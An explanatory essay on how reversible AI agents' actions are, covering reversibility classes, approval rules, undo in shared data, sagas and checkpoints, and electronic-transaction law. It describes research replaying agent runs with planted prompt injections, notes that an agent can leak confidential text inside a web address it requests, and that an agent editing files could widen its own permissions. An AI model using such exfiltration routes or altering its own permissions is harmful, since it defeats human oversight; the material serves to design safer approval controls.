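People often say that someone has undone a mistake when they have only compensated for it or been forgiven. Compensation is a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it, such as sending a correction after quoting the wrong price. Forgiveness changes how the injured party treats the person at fault. A supplier may forgive someone for leaking its contracts to a rival, but the rival still has the contracts.

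Reversibility is also different from low severity. A misprint in a leaflet already sent to customers is irreversible but hardly matters. Losing a hospital's booking system for an hour can be very serious for the patients who needed it during that hour, even if the outage may be fully reversible.

Four ordinary cases show how these ideas come apart:

| Case | What someone can restore | What may remain | Best description |
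|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted file in a bin that empties after 30 days | The file, until day 30 | Work that people couldn't do without it | Reversal for 30 days, then loss unless someone has a backup |
| Recalled message that the recipient has read | The mailbox as it was before | What the recipient knows | Irreversible, though a correction may compensate |
| Folder open to outsiders for five minutes | The sharing setting | Copies and knowledge, if anyone opened it | Depends on whether anyone looked |
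| Refunded payment | The amount | Two entries in the accounts, perhaps a fee, and days without the money | Compensation |

The folder is the hardest case because whether the action can be undone depends on what strangers did during those five minutes, which nobody could have known when the agent changed the setting. If a reliable access log shows that no outsider opened the folder, restricting access again reverses the action completely. If the log doesn't cover visitors who aren't signed in, the company may never find out whether any of them opened it.

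### Three conditions and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, try to make such judgements before an agent acts. Their preprint from November 2026 sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- **Record:** a version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the whole of the earlier state.
- **Authority:** the actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
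- **No outside exposure:** no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first condition. It can show that the folder used to be private, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make it private again or to erase what a stranger learned from reading a contract.

Waghmare and Sufi then sort the actions that an agent can take into five classes, each with a suggested rule. The supplier examples are invented:

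| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Supplier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Read a supplier's address |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify | Edit an address when the employee can restore the old version |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Place an order that the company can cancel for a fixed fee |
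| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access | Ask each time | Change who can open a folder |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without a person's approval | Email a contract to an outsider |

If a call has several effects, the highest class applies. An unclassified tool counts as R4. A company can lower some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but if the save fails, the action keeps its original class. This doesn't work for disclosures, because a backup doesn't affect what outsiders know.

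The treatment of notifications is more debatable. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. But if an edit to a ticket happens to trigger a notification, the notification doesn't change the edit's class. Someone who counts the notification as disclosure will reasonably choose a higher class.

In the supplier clean-up, the 40 merges and 12 deletions could count as R1 if the employee can restore the records herself and no outsider has seen the changes. The folder would be at least R3 and the three emails R4. The software would then have prompted her only about the folder and the emails.

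### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115 (57%) are in R4, the least reversible class, and 31 (15%) are in R1, the class for exact restoration. These are draft labels, and each reflects the broadest effect a tool can have, so a tool may be R4 even if most uses of it are harmless. The figures also don't measure how often agents use each tool.

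Many tools come with hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes and compared the results with the labels in their registry for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference would change whether the software asks for approval. No hint exists for compensable actions, so the conversion never produced R2, the class for them. The registry's labels are also drafts, so a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong.

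Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools. He left two unrated for lack of evidence, and 75 of his 148 ratings (51%) matched the registry. For 139 of the ratings, he approved an AI's proposals in batches, so the review was neither independent nor blind. The 51% figure understates agreement across the whole registry because the sample included every tool from the two smallest classes. If the match rate for each class held across the registry, about 74% of its labels would match.

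The review's labels matched 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. The review put the other 30 in higher classes. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. Wrong labels do the most damage in R1 because an agent may take R1 actions without asking, even though they change something.

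### Would the classes save people from approving?

Waghmare and Sufi also examined 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, somebody had planted instructions in the material that the agent read. The researchers worked out which calls would have required approval under each rule, without rerunning the agents.

Their own rule combines the classes with a "session guard". Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data to an outsider as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Of 47 successful attacks, the researchers could link 29 to a particular call:

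| Rule | Requests in 1,209 runs without an attack | Attack calls that would have triggered a request, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Classes with session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same classes, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

The classes produced nine more requests than the much simpler rule of asking about every change, although the researchers had expected them to produce fewer. This may be because the recorded tasks included many bookings, orders and account changes, few of which anyone could undo exactly.

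The guard did cover 11 more attacks, all because it treated opening a web page as a possible leak. An agent that requests a web address can put confidential text in the address, where the site's owner can read it. When the researchers treated web pages as ordinary reading, the advantage disappeared. Practitioners are much more willing to grant agents read-only access than other kinds, but this result suggests that read-only access is less safe than it sounds. The replay can't show whether people would have refused the extra requests.

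### Testing the undo

In the most concrete part of the preprint, Waghmare and Sufi tested whether particular undo steps work. They changed small invented files and databases as an agent would, sometimes added a later change by a colleague, and then tried to recover the earlier state. The Git tests used commits, which are saved changes, and the database tests used SQLite, a small database program.

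| Agent's action | Undo step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | Put back a saved copy | Original restored |
| Edits a file, then a colleague edits another paragraph | Put back a saved copy | Original restored, colleague's work erased |
| Makes a commit | Step back one commit | Earlier state restored |
| Makes a commit in the middle of combining two branches | Step back one commit | Files restored, but Git loses its record that the combination is unfinished |
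| Makes a commit, then a colleague makes another | Step back one commit | Colleague's commit removed from the branch, agent's commit still there |
| Creates a database table | Delete the table | Restored, except that automatic numbering leaves an empty internal table behind |
| Creates a table, then a colleague adds a row | Delete the table | Colleague's row erased |
| Changes a database record | Database's built-in rollback | Fails, because the database has already made the change permanent |

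In the test with the colleague's row, deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, which is all the planning definition requires. But it also destroyed the colleague's work. Restoring the earlier state is the wrong goal once other people have added to the data.

Some of the procedures avoided this by first checking for later changes and leaving the decision to a person if they found any. For files, a procedure that compared the versions could also remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's, as long as the two edits were in separate paragraphs.

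When a closed browser tab was reopened, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. No single reversibility label for "close tab" can therefore be right in every case, roughly as Faber and colleagues' definition implies.

Each of these tests used only a few sample texts. The researchers chose the tests to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in offices. No test involved two people making changes at the same time. The tests still justify the preprint's warning that having an undo command isn't a good enough reason to let an agent act alone.

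### Two other ways to classify actions

Zhai and colleagues use four classes. An action is idempotent if it leaves the world unchanged, reversible if another action exactly undoes it, compensable if a further action leads to an acceptable state, and irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. (In most computing texts, "idempotent" means that repeating an action changes nothing further, which is a weaker property.)

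Zhai and colleagues consider users who change their minds while an agent is working. If the agent has booked an indoor dinner and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue, the booking conflicts with the new request. If the booking is compensable, the agent can cancel it at a cost. If it is irreversible, the agent can't fully meet the new request, however well it plans. Zhai and colleagues summarise this as "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Their proof shows that the result follows directly from the definitions, but it is still a useful reminder that a better model can't fix a tool without a cancel function.

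They also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools

If the supplier agent can read, edit, delete to a bin, change sharing and send mail, a reader using Zhai and colleagues' definitions could count the first four as reversible. The reversible share of its tools, ρ, would then be 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and removing its access to mail would raise ρ to 1. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least a share 1 − ρ of an agent's actions will have unavoidable negative consequences. But this follows only if the agent uses its irreversible tools at least as often as their share of its tools would suggest. An agent with one mail tool and four reversible ones might send a thousand emails or none.

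Their algorithm goes back to the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, compensates for what it has to, and continues from there. They tested it in a set of 1,008 runs with simulated tools. Its results scored 3.07 out of 5, statistically indistinguishable from the 3.17 for starting again. It discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, but used about 17% more tokens. Their definition of state does not include token use.

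The classifications can differ widely on a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put a message to outsiders in R4. Which is right depends on the email's content. A correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential price list.

POLAR, a program by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replaces classes with a score between 0 and 1. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the change, using rules that a person has written for each tool:

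- A step with an exact inverse gets a weight *w*, which reflects how confident the rule's author is.
- A step with an inverse that works only under some condition gets *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- A step that someone can only compensate gets w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible step, or one with effects outside the system, gets 0.

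The lowest-scoring step determines the score of the whole sequence. A compensable step with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855, above POLAR's threshold of 0.80. If another step scores 0, the whole sequence scores 0 and POLAR blocks the action.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The clearest gains were for weaker models on the airline tasks. At the retailer, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted, which probably explains some of the drops in score there.

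Even the gains may not have come from the score. When the researchers removed most of the rules for one model, so that POLAR blocked almost every change, the airline results improved by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set. Blocking nearly everything therefore worked about as well as looking for a way to undo each change. POLAR also never carried out the undo sequences it proposed, so a high score means only that the rules someone wrote describe a way to undo the change. Waghmare and Sufi's tests show how often such a description can leave something out.

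### Does an undoable action need approval?

Faber and colleagues mention that, for a planner that acts as it goes, "applying reversible actions is safe". Many people would draw a practical conclusion from this, which runs:

1. The point of prior approval is to prevent lasting harm.
2. If someone can undo an action, it causes no lasting harm.
3. So approval of an undoable action prevents nothing that matters.
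4. Approval takes time and attention, and frequent requests make people careless about the important ones.
5. So agents should take undoable actions without asking.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design for security teams in which an agent can isolate an email or cut off a live session by itself, but needs a person's permission to wipe data or destroy a credential. For every action it proposes, the agent must also write an undo script that an analyst can run with one click.

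The evidence on approval fatigue supports Premise 4 well. Shi and DiFranzo likewise recommend focusing people's attention on changes that are consequential and hard to reverse. They also include cases of high uncertainty and actions that affect people other than the user, and some of these actions can be undone.

Premise 1 is incomplete, because approval also settles who has the right to decide. An agent that shares the head of purchasing's folder for five minutes without her agreement breaks the company's sharing rule, even if nobody looks inside the folder.

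Premise 2 has more serious problems. One is that people may notice the mistake too late. Suppose a company reviews its supplier list every quarter and its bin keeps deleted records for 30 days. If wrong deletions are spread evenly over the quarter, about two-thirds of them will be past recovery by the review, even though each was reversible when the agent made it. Waghmare and Sufi's rule for R1, "act, then notify", reduces this problem if someone reads the notice.

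Small changes can also become hard to undo as they accumulate. If an agent merges 40 supplier records a day and somebody finds after ten working days that it has been merging separate companies with similar names, someone has to check 400 merges. At five minutes each, that takes more than 33 hours. Restoring the whole database to its state before the merges would be quicker but would erase everyone else's work since then. POLAR's score wouldn't reflect this problem, because 400 equally reversible steps score the same as one.

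Disclosure is a clearer exception. A defender of the argument can reply that an action that reveals something to outsiders was never undoable, and Waghmare and Sufi's third condition supports that reply. But the agent has to decide whether to act before anyone knows whether an outsider will look. To be safe, it must treat every action that *could* reveal something as irreversible, so the argument no longer covers many ordinary sharing changes and some web requests.

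Undoing an action also doesn't cancel harm that has already happened. In *SENTINEL-RL*, the agent first tries every containment measure in a simulated copy of the network, partly to avoid isolating the only working server that translates web names into addresses. Somebody could reconnect that server with one click, but until then much of the network might not work.

A reversible action can weaken the safeguards that keep later actions reversible. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, lets its agent edit files in the user's project folders without approval. Edits elsewhere in the user's home folder always need approval because they could change the agent's own permissions. Such a file would be easy to restore, but by then the agent might have used its new permissions to do something irreversible.

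The argument survives in a narrower form. An agent can reasonably act without asking if all of these hold:

- Someone has tested the undo under the conditions in which the agent works, including with later changes by colleagues.
- A particular person will learn of the action while the undo still works and has the authority to use it.
- Little harm can happen before then, and no outsider can see the change.
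- The action can't alter the agent's permissions, the logs or the backups.
- A limit on the number of changes keeps the total small enough to repair.

An agent that merges up to 40 supplier records a day and sends the employee a list each evening could meet these conditions, though a company would have to test its database to be sure. Opening the folder wouldn't meet them. These conditions are stricter than asking whether the software has an undo button, so they will let fewer actions go ahead without a person's approval.

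### Contracts that nobody reviewed

American law has dealt with a version of this question since 1999, when the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act was published as a model for states to adopt. The Act covers "automated transactions", in which the acts of one or both sides "are not reviewed by an individual in the ordinary course" (quoted in Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*). Its drafters had in mind programs such as those that reorder goods when stock runs low. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the Act also applies to AI agents that buy things for people.

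Section 14 allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". This explanation fits a written reordering rule better than an instruction such as "keep us stocked", which leaves the criterion for reordering to the model.

Section 14 of the Act is a precedent for letting an agent act without prior approval, but it doesn't rely on the action being reversible. A contract formed under it can bind the parties whether or not they can cancel it. The Act attributes an electronic agent's actions to the person who uses it, so that person bears the risk.

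Under Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid the result if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. On learning of the mistake, the individual must promptly tell the other party and take reasonable steps to return what they received. They must also not have benefited from what they received. The Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error* is one state's version of this rule.

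Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website could therefore cancel the order if the shop had no confirmation screen. According to the official comment, the rule is meant to encourage such screens. The parties can't remove this protection by contract. The requirement about benefits resembles Waghmare and Sufi's condition on exposure. If the buyer received information, returning it may not be enough, according to the comment, because access to it is already a benefit.

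Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses purchases by AI agents that go beyond what a user authorised, and cites the Act as letting users reverse transactions under certain conditions. The Act's official comment, however, limits this protection to human errors. It treats an electronic agent's error as a system error, which falls under other rules.

So if the purchasing department's own agent orders 1,000 printer cartridges instead of 100, the company probably can't rely on the protection for individuals. Another part of section 10 might help, because it covers machine errors as well as human ones. It applies if the company and the seller had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a query about any order over twice the usual size. If only the seller failed to follow the procedure, and the query would have caught the mistake, the company could avoid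 the order. Without such an agreement, the company would have to rely on the rest of its contract or the general law of mistake. A company that wants to undo its agent's purchases would do better to negotiate a cancellation period before the agent starts buying.

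## How undo works when several people and agents share the data

Dozens of people may work in a shared database before anyone notices an agent's mistake. Some of them will have corrected, copied or relied on what the agent wrote, so restoring the earlier data may do new damage.

Suppose that at 9:00 an agent changes the payment term for 40 suppliers from 30 days to 60. At 9:20 a colleague who has just spoken to one of them, supplier 17, sets its term to 45 days and enters a new phone number. At 10:00 the head of purchasing learns that nobody agreed to 60 days and wants to undo the agent's changes.

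### Four ways to undo the same change

She could restore the whole database to its state at 8:59. This is simple, and nobody has to work out what the agent did. But it erases the 45 days, the phone number and everything else that people entered during the hour.

Most single-user programs offer last-in-first-out undo, which reverses the latest change first. To reach the agent's changes, a user would have to undo a colleague's later changes and then redo them. In *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, a 1994 paper on group editors, Prakash and Knister warn that other people may then see their work vanish for a while for no apparent reason. A redone change can also give a wrong result once an earlier change is missing.

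Selective undo reverses only the agent's changes. It returns the payment terms of 39 suppliers to 30 days and keeps the new phone number. It can't simply reverse the agent's change to supplier 17's term, because the colleague has since changed the same field.

A three-way merge compares two versions of the data with a common starting point, called the base. To undo the agent's work, the software uses the state just after the agent finished as the base, and compares it with the state before the agent started and the state now. If only one of the two differs from the base, the software keeps that one. If both differ from it and from each other, the software reports a conflict:

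| Field | 9:01 (base) | 8:59 | 10:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment term, other 39 suppliers | 60 days | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Phone number, supplier 17 | Old | Old | New | New |
| Payment term, supplier 17 | 60 days | 30 days | 45 days | Conflict |

Git's `revert` command works much like this. A merge needs only three saved versions, not a list of individual changes, but the versions don't show who made each change. If someone else had edited a supplier between 8:59 and 9:01, the merge would undo that edit too. A program that compared whole records instead of fields would also report a conflict over the phone number.

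In this case, selective undo and the merge both leave one field for a person to decide. She should probably keep the 45 days, since her colleague checked that figure with the supplier and nothing the agent wrote is left in the field. Other dependencies are harder to find. If the colleague had also doubled an order because 60 days gave the company longer to pay, the software would treat the order as unrelated and leave it doubled.

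### Selective undo in group editors

Prakash and Knister added selective undo to DistEdit, a toolkit for building text editors that several people can use at once. In text, even an unrelated change can interfere with an undo, because it moves everything after it. Suppose a document contains "abcd". One person inserts "x" at position 4, and another then inserts "y" at position 1, so the text becomes "yabcxd". If the first person now undoes their change, the software has to delete the character at position 5, because position 4 now holds "c".

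DistEdit finds the right position as follows:

1. It finds the change to undo, *A*, in a list of all changes.
2. It checks whether *A* conflicts with the next change, *B*, which means that the two can't swap places.
3. If they don't conflict, it swaps them. It rewrites *A* as *A′*, the change that the first person would have made if *B* had already happened, and rewrites *B* as *B′*, the change that the second person would have made without *A*.
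4. It repeats this until the rewritten *A* is at the end of the list, and then carries out its opposite.

Starting from any state *s*, both orders must give the same text:

s, then A, then B = s, then B′, then A′

The aim of undoing *A* is to produce the document that would exist if *A* had never happened but everything else had. Sun (2010), in *Operational Transformation Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, gives the same aim for operational transformation, a family of methods now common in shared editors.

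If software skips the conflict check, an undo can leave the data in a state it was never in before. In an example from Prakash and Knister, a circle has a radius of 6. One operation doubles it to 12, and a later one sets it to 4. If the software then undoes the doubling by halving the radius, the circle ends up with a radius of 2.

A conflict check can also be too strict. DistEdit at first treated changes to neighbouring characters as conflicts. If Ann deleted a word letter by letter and Bob then typed something right after it, Ann couldn't undo any of her deletions. When the developers relaxed the rule, undo sometimes restored letters in the wrong order, so "abcd" could come back as "acbd". They solved this by storing a marker with each change to fix its place relative to its neighbours.

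*Undo as concurrent inverse in group editors* (2002) presents a method that can undo any operation at any time in a shared text editor. It treats the undo as an edit that reverses the original operation, made at the same time as the changes that followed that operation.

That guarantee covers inserting and deleting items in a sequence, such as the characters in a text. It doesn't ensure that the result makes sense. Suppose the payment term were ordinary text. The agent deletes "30" and types "60", and then a colleague deletes "60" and types "45". Undoing the agent's edit brings back the "30", so the field might now read "3045". A database needs a rule for the whole field, such as keeping the latest value that a person entered.

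Prakash and Knister also tried global undo, which reverses the latest change no matter who made it. Users found it confusing because they couldn't predict what it would reverse. An agent that makes a change every few seconds would make this much worse, since the latest change would often be one the agent had made somewhere the user wasn't looking.

When part of a larger action conflicts with later work, DistEdit undoes as much of the action as it can. That is sensible for the payment terms, because correcting 39 suppliers is better than correcting none. It would be a bad way to undo a merge of two supplier records, where the agent moved the orders from one record to the other and then deleted the empty one. Undoing only half of the merge could leave a supplier without its orders. The software should therefore undo each merge completely or not at all, but still undo the other merges if one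 can't be undone.

### Rewind, repair, replay

Selective undo works only if the software handled everyone else's changes correctly, so it fails if the mistake was in the software's own settings. An administrator, or an agent doing an administrator's work, might misconfigure a spam filter so that the mail server throws away good messages for an hour. Restoring a backup would repair the filter but wouldn't recover the lost mail.

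Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a mail system that can recover from this. A separate program sits between the users and the mail server and records each request, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one", before the server handles it. Recovery then has three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The storage system returns the whole server, including its operating system, to a state from before the mistake.
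2. **Repair.** The administrator corrects the filter, or changes anything else that needs it.
3. **Replay.** The separate program sends the recorded requests to the repaired server, which now delivers the good messages.

The record contains what people asked for, not what the faulty server did, so replaying it doesn't bring the fault back. For the payment terms, this method would rewind to 8:59, leave out the agent's changes and replay everyone else's. The colleague's request, "set the term to 45 days", works whatever the term was before, so supplier 17 would end up with a 45-day term and the new phone number.

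Replay can contradict what people have already seen. If the corrected filter removes a message that someone read at 9:30, the message would seem to vanish from her inbox. The system stores a hash of what each user saw and compares it with the result of the same request during replay. If a message has changed or disappeared, the system puts an explanation and an apology in the user's mailbox. It ignores new messages and changes in order.

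A repair may also change text that someone has already acted on. If a user deleted a message because of that text, the system can't tell whether she would still want to delete it, so it can cancel the deletion and let her decide. The same caution would apply in a shared database if the colleague had deleted a supplier because the agent's 60 days made the entry look fake.

Senders outside the company are harder to deal with. A customer who has been told that his message failed may have phoned instead, so the system doesn't deliver that message during replay. Brown and Patterson therefore delay the final failure notice, typically by four hours. The system immediately tells the sender that the first attempt failed and that it will keep trying. If the administrator repairs the server before the delay ends, the message still arrives.

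In a test that simulated 10,000 users at peak load, the system added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to typical mail sessions. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of requests. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes with a method that let the administrator reverse the rewind, or eight seconds with one that didn't. Replay was only about 1.3 times as fast as the busiest original traffic, so replaying an hour of that traffic would take about 46 minutes. Meanwhile, users could read their mail but not change anything, and new messages had to wait.

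The 2003 tests measured the software, not the people using it. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested the tool with human participants and found benefits for dependability, as well as behaviour that needed improvement.

### Repeating only what the mistake affected

Suppose a program reads the supplier list at 9:30 and plans the company's payments for the quarter. Selective undo at 10:00 would correct the supplier list but leave a payment plan based on 60 days.

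Retro, a system for recovering from break-ins, deals with this kind of knock-on effect. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes how Retro records the dependencies between actions during a computer's normal use. To repair the damage, it reverses the direct effects of the unwanted action, then reruns the legitimate actions which that action influenced. In the supplier example, this approach would restore the payment terms and rerun the payment plan, but it wouldn't need to rerun a program that had read only the phone numbers.

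Retro's recording slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day, depending on the work. Its successor, Warp (2011), was for web applications with a database. It could roll back individual rows and replay what people had done in their browsers. On the wiki software MediaWiki, it reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24% to 27% and stored 2 to 3.2 gigabytes a day. These figures come from old machines, so a company would have to measure the overhead again, but it was clearly much lower when the system tracked one application instead of a whole computer.

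Damage can also spread from one computer to another. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, extends Retro's approach to several machines, but only in an early prototype. All the machines would have to take part, and a supplier's computers would not.

The University of Washington course notes *undo & selective replay* point out that restoring and replaying isn't enough when a failure is deterministic. The same input would cause the same failure again, so somebody has to change the input, the code or the environment. AI agents create nearly the opposite problem, because the same instruction can lead to different steps the second time. Rerunning an agent to recover the useful part of its work might therefore introduce new mistakes. Replaying its recorded tool calls would avoid that, but some of those calls may depend on data that the repair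 has changed.

### Sagas: a compensation for every step

A company can't restore a supplier's inbox or an airline's booking system to an earlier state. For work that spans several companies' systems, designers often use sagas, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in "Sagas" (1987) to solve a problem with long database jobs. A database normally treats a job as a transaction, in which either every change takes effect or none does, but a transaction that lasts for hours can keep other people waiting.

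A saga divides the job into shorter transactions, T1 to Tn, and gives each a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. If every step succeeds, the job is done. If the step after Tj fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Cancelling a seat on a flight, for example, adds one to the number of free seats but doesn't reset that number to its old value, because other passengers may have booked in the meantime.

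The supplier clean-up could run as a saga like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Merge 40 records | Split them again from saved copies |
| T2 | Delete 12 records | Put them back |
| T3 | Open the folder to outsiders | Restore the old sharing setting |
| T4 | Email supplier A | Send a correction |
| T5 | Email supplier B | Send a correction |
| T6 | Email supplier C | Send a correction |

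Suppose T6 fails because supplier C's address no longer exists. The software sends corrections to B and A, closes the folder and restores 11 of the 12 deleted records. The database rejects the twelfth because a colleague noticed that supplier was missing and entered it again, and the database allows each tax number only once.

The saga is now stuck, since trying again will fail for the same reason. Garcia-Molina and Salem foresaw compensations that keep failing and suggested, among other things, handing them to a person. Here, somebody would have to compare the old record with the new one and combine them. If the software undid the steps strictly in reverse order, the 40 merged records would have to wait for that, even though splitting them doesn't depend on the twelfth supplier. It would be better to split them straight away and report the one record that needs attention.

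Reverse order is also wrong for the folder, because the software would send two corrections before closing a folder that might be leaking contracts. Only steps that depend on each other have to be undone in reverse order, so the most urgent compensation can often go first. A mistyped address also doesn't justify undoing 40 good merges. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed a saga to continue from a saved point, so somebody could correct the address and let the job finish.

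The colleague entered the supplier again because sagas let other people see unfinished work. A single transaction would have hidden the deletions until the whole job succeeded, though it couldn't have hidden the emails.

### Sagas for AI agents

SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng described in 2025, applies the idea to groups of AI agents. It stores the plan and the dependencies between its steps outside the agents' conversations, and it uses separate agents to check the results. In one test, a delayed flight disrupts the airport pick-ups and cooking planned for a Thanksgiving dinner. Chang and Geng report that language models working alone lost track of such constraints, while SagaLLM handled them better. But the tests were planning exercises, so they don't show whether a compensation would work with a real airline, which may refuse to cancel a booking.

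STRATUS, from Yinfang Chen and colleagues (2025), uses undo for trial and error. Its agents repair faults in cloud systems and can take only actions that the software can undo. If a repair makes the system less healthy, STRATUS reverses it and the agents try something else. On two collections of test problems, it fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. A cloud system suits this method because software can restore much of its configuration and measure its health within minutes. A supplier list has no such measure, and people may not notice a wrong merge for weeks.

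### Restoring the agent without restoring the world

Many agent programs save checkpoints of a session so that a long task can resume after a crash. Suppose the program saves one at 14:02, the agent emails suppliers A and B at 14:03, and the program then crashes. Resuming from the checkpoint returns the session to its 14:02 state but doesn't unsend the emails. Because the restored session has no record of them, the agent is likely to send them again.

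The opposite mismatch can be worse. Suppose an administrator restores the database to its state before the merges but leaves the agent's session unchanged. According to the session text, the agent has already copied everything from record 31 into record 12, so it deletes record 31 as a leftover. But the restore undid that copying, so the deletion removes the only stored copy of that supplier's contract number.

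Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, propose restoring the environment and the session together while keeping some of what the agent has learned. If *s* is the state of the environment, *h* the session text and *M* a separate memory, a rollback from time *t* to an earlier time *r* does this:

(s at t, h at t, M) → (s at r, h at r, updated M)

The memory holds the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the last failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, because a statement such as "the records are merged" would be false after the rollback. Without any memory, the agent might repeat the mistake.

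The system also has to choose how far back to go. A language model looks for the part of the run that probably caused the failure, then picks the latest checkpoint in that part from which the agent could avoid the failure. This keeps as much good work as possible.

In tests on three sets of long tasks, the method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other approaches. But it assumes that the software can restore the environment. In an office, the program should also record completed outside actions in a list that no rollback can erase. It can give every email or payment a unique ID, so that the receiving service recognises and ignores repeated requests. The ID has to stay the same when the agent tries again, so the program must store it outside the checkpoint.

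When an agent keeps notes between sessions, undoing its mistake also means correcting those notes. If the agent has noted that "standard payment terms are 60 days", it may repeat the mistake next month, even after somebody has corrected the supplier records. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving such information than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback "the rarest capability". They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete census, and it covers research more than commercial products.

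### Postponing the effect

A company can avoid much of this by delaying when an agent's actions affect anyone else. The agent can draft an email, propose changes in a copy of the data, or put code on a separate branch for a colleague to review before merging. People can then discard work they don't want without having to undo anything.

IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent reads job-completion forms and decides whether each form should update an existing record or create a new one. A wrong decision could overwrite a good record and affect what people are paid. CJ Combs, a consultant on the project, added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary area and notifies an employee, who can correct mistakes there.

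Drafts can go out of date, though. Suppose the agent had only proposed its 40 changes at 9:00, and the head of purchasing accepted them at 10:00. If the software just wrote the proposed values, it would replace her colleague's 45 days with 60. It has to check at 10:00 whether anyone has changed the data since the agent read it, so a draft needs much the same merge as an undo. But with a draft, the conflict appears before anyone has relied on the agent's version.

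Mail programs use short delays in a similar way. Gmail lets a sender cancel a message for up to 30 seconds, and Outlook users can set a rule that holds outgoing mail for up to two hours. Thirty seconds is enough for a person who notices a wrong address as she clicks "send", but it is almost useless when an agent works while its user is in a meeting. The purchasing employee's agent could instead hold its three emails until she had read a summary of the run.

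Waiting delays answers to customers, and some emails are urgent. The order of the steps can reduce this problem. If the agent merges the records first, waits for the employee to check them and sends the emails last, a mistake in the merging does no harm outside the company.

### Which products can undo one agent's work?

The most widely used products offer only part of what the 10:00 case requires. In Google Docs, the undo command reverses a person's own recent edits, while restoring from the version history returns the whole document to an earlier state. The head of purchasing couldn't use undo to reverse the agent's edits, and restoring an earlier version would erase her colleague's work.

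MediaWiki comes closer. Its rollback command reverses the latest unbroken series of edits by one user on a page. If each supplier had its own page and the agent had its own account, rollback would work on 39 of the 40 pages. It would fail on supplier 17's page, because the colleague made the latest edit there. MediaWiki can also undo an older edit if no later edit conflicts with it. In Git, an administrator can find the agent's commits by author and revert them one by one, if the agent committed under its own name.

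Rubrik, a data security company, sells a "rewind" feature for agents. IT Brew reports that the feature takes snapshots and can roll back unwanted changes agents make to files, databases, configurations and code. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi warned that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo. A buyer should also test whether the 9:20 correction survives a rewind, because a snapshot alone restores whatever was there before, including a colleague's old phone number.

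A company can build a basic version itself. Avinash Rajeev of the consulting firm PwC recommends that agents leave critical changes to scripts, which can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact opposite operation. For shared data, the file should also contain the value the agent wrote. The undo script can then return each supplier's term to 30 days only if it is still 60. It would restore the term for 39 suppliers and list the fortieth for a person to check.

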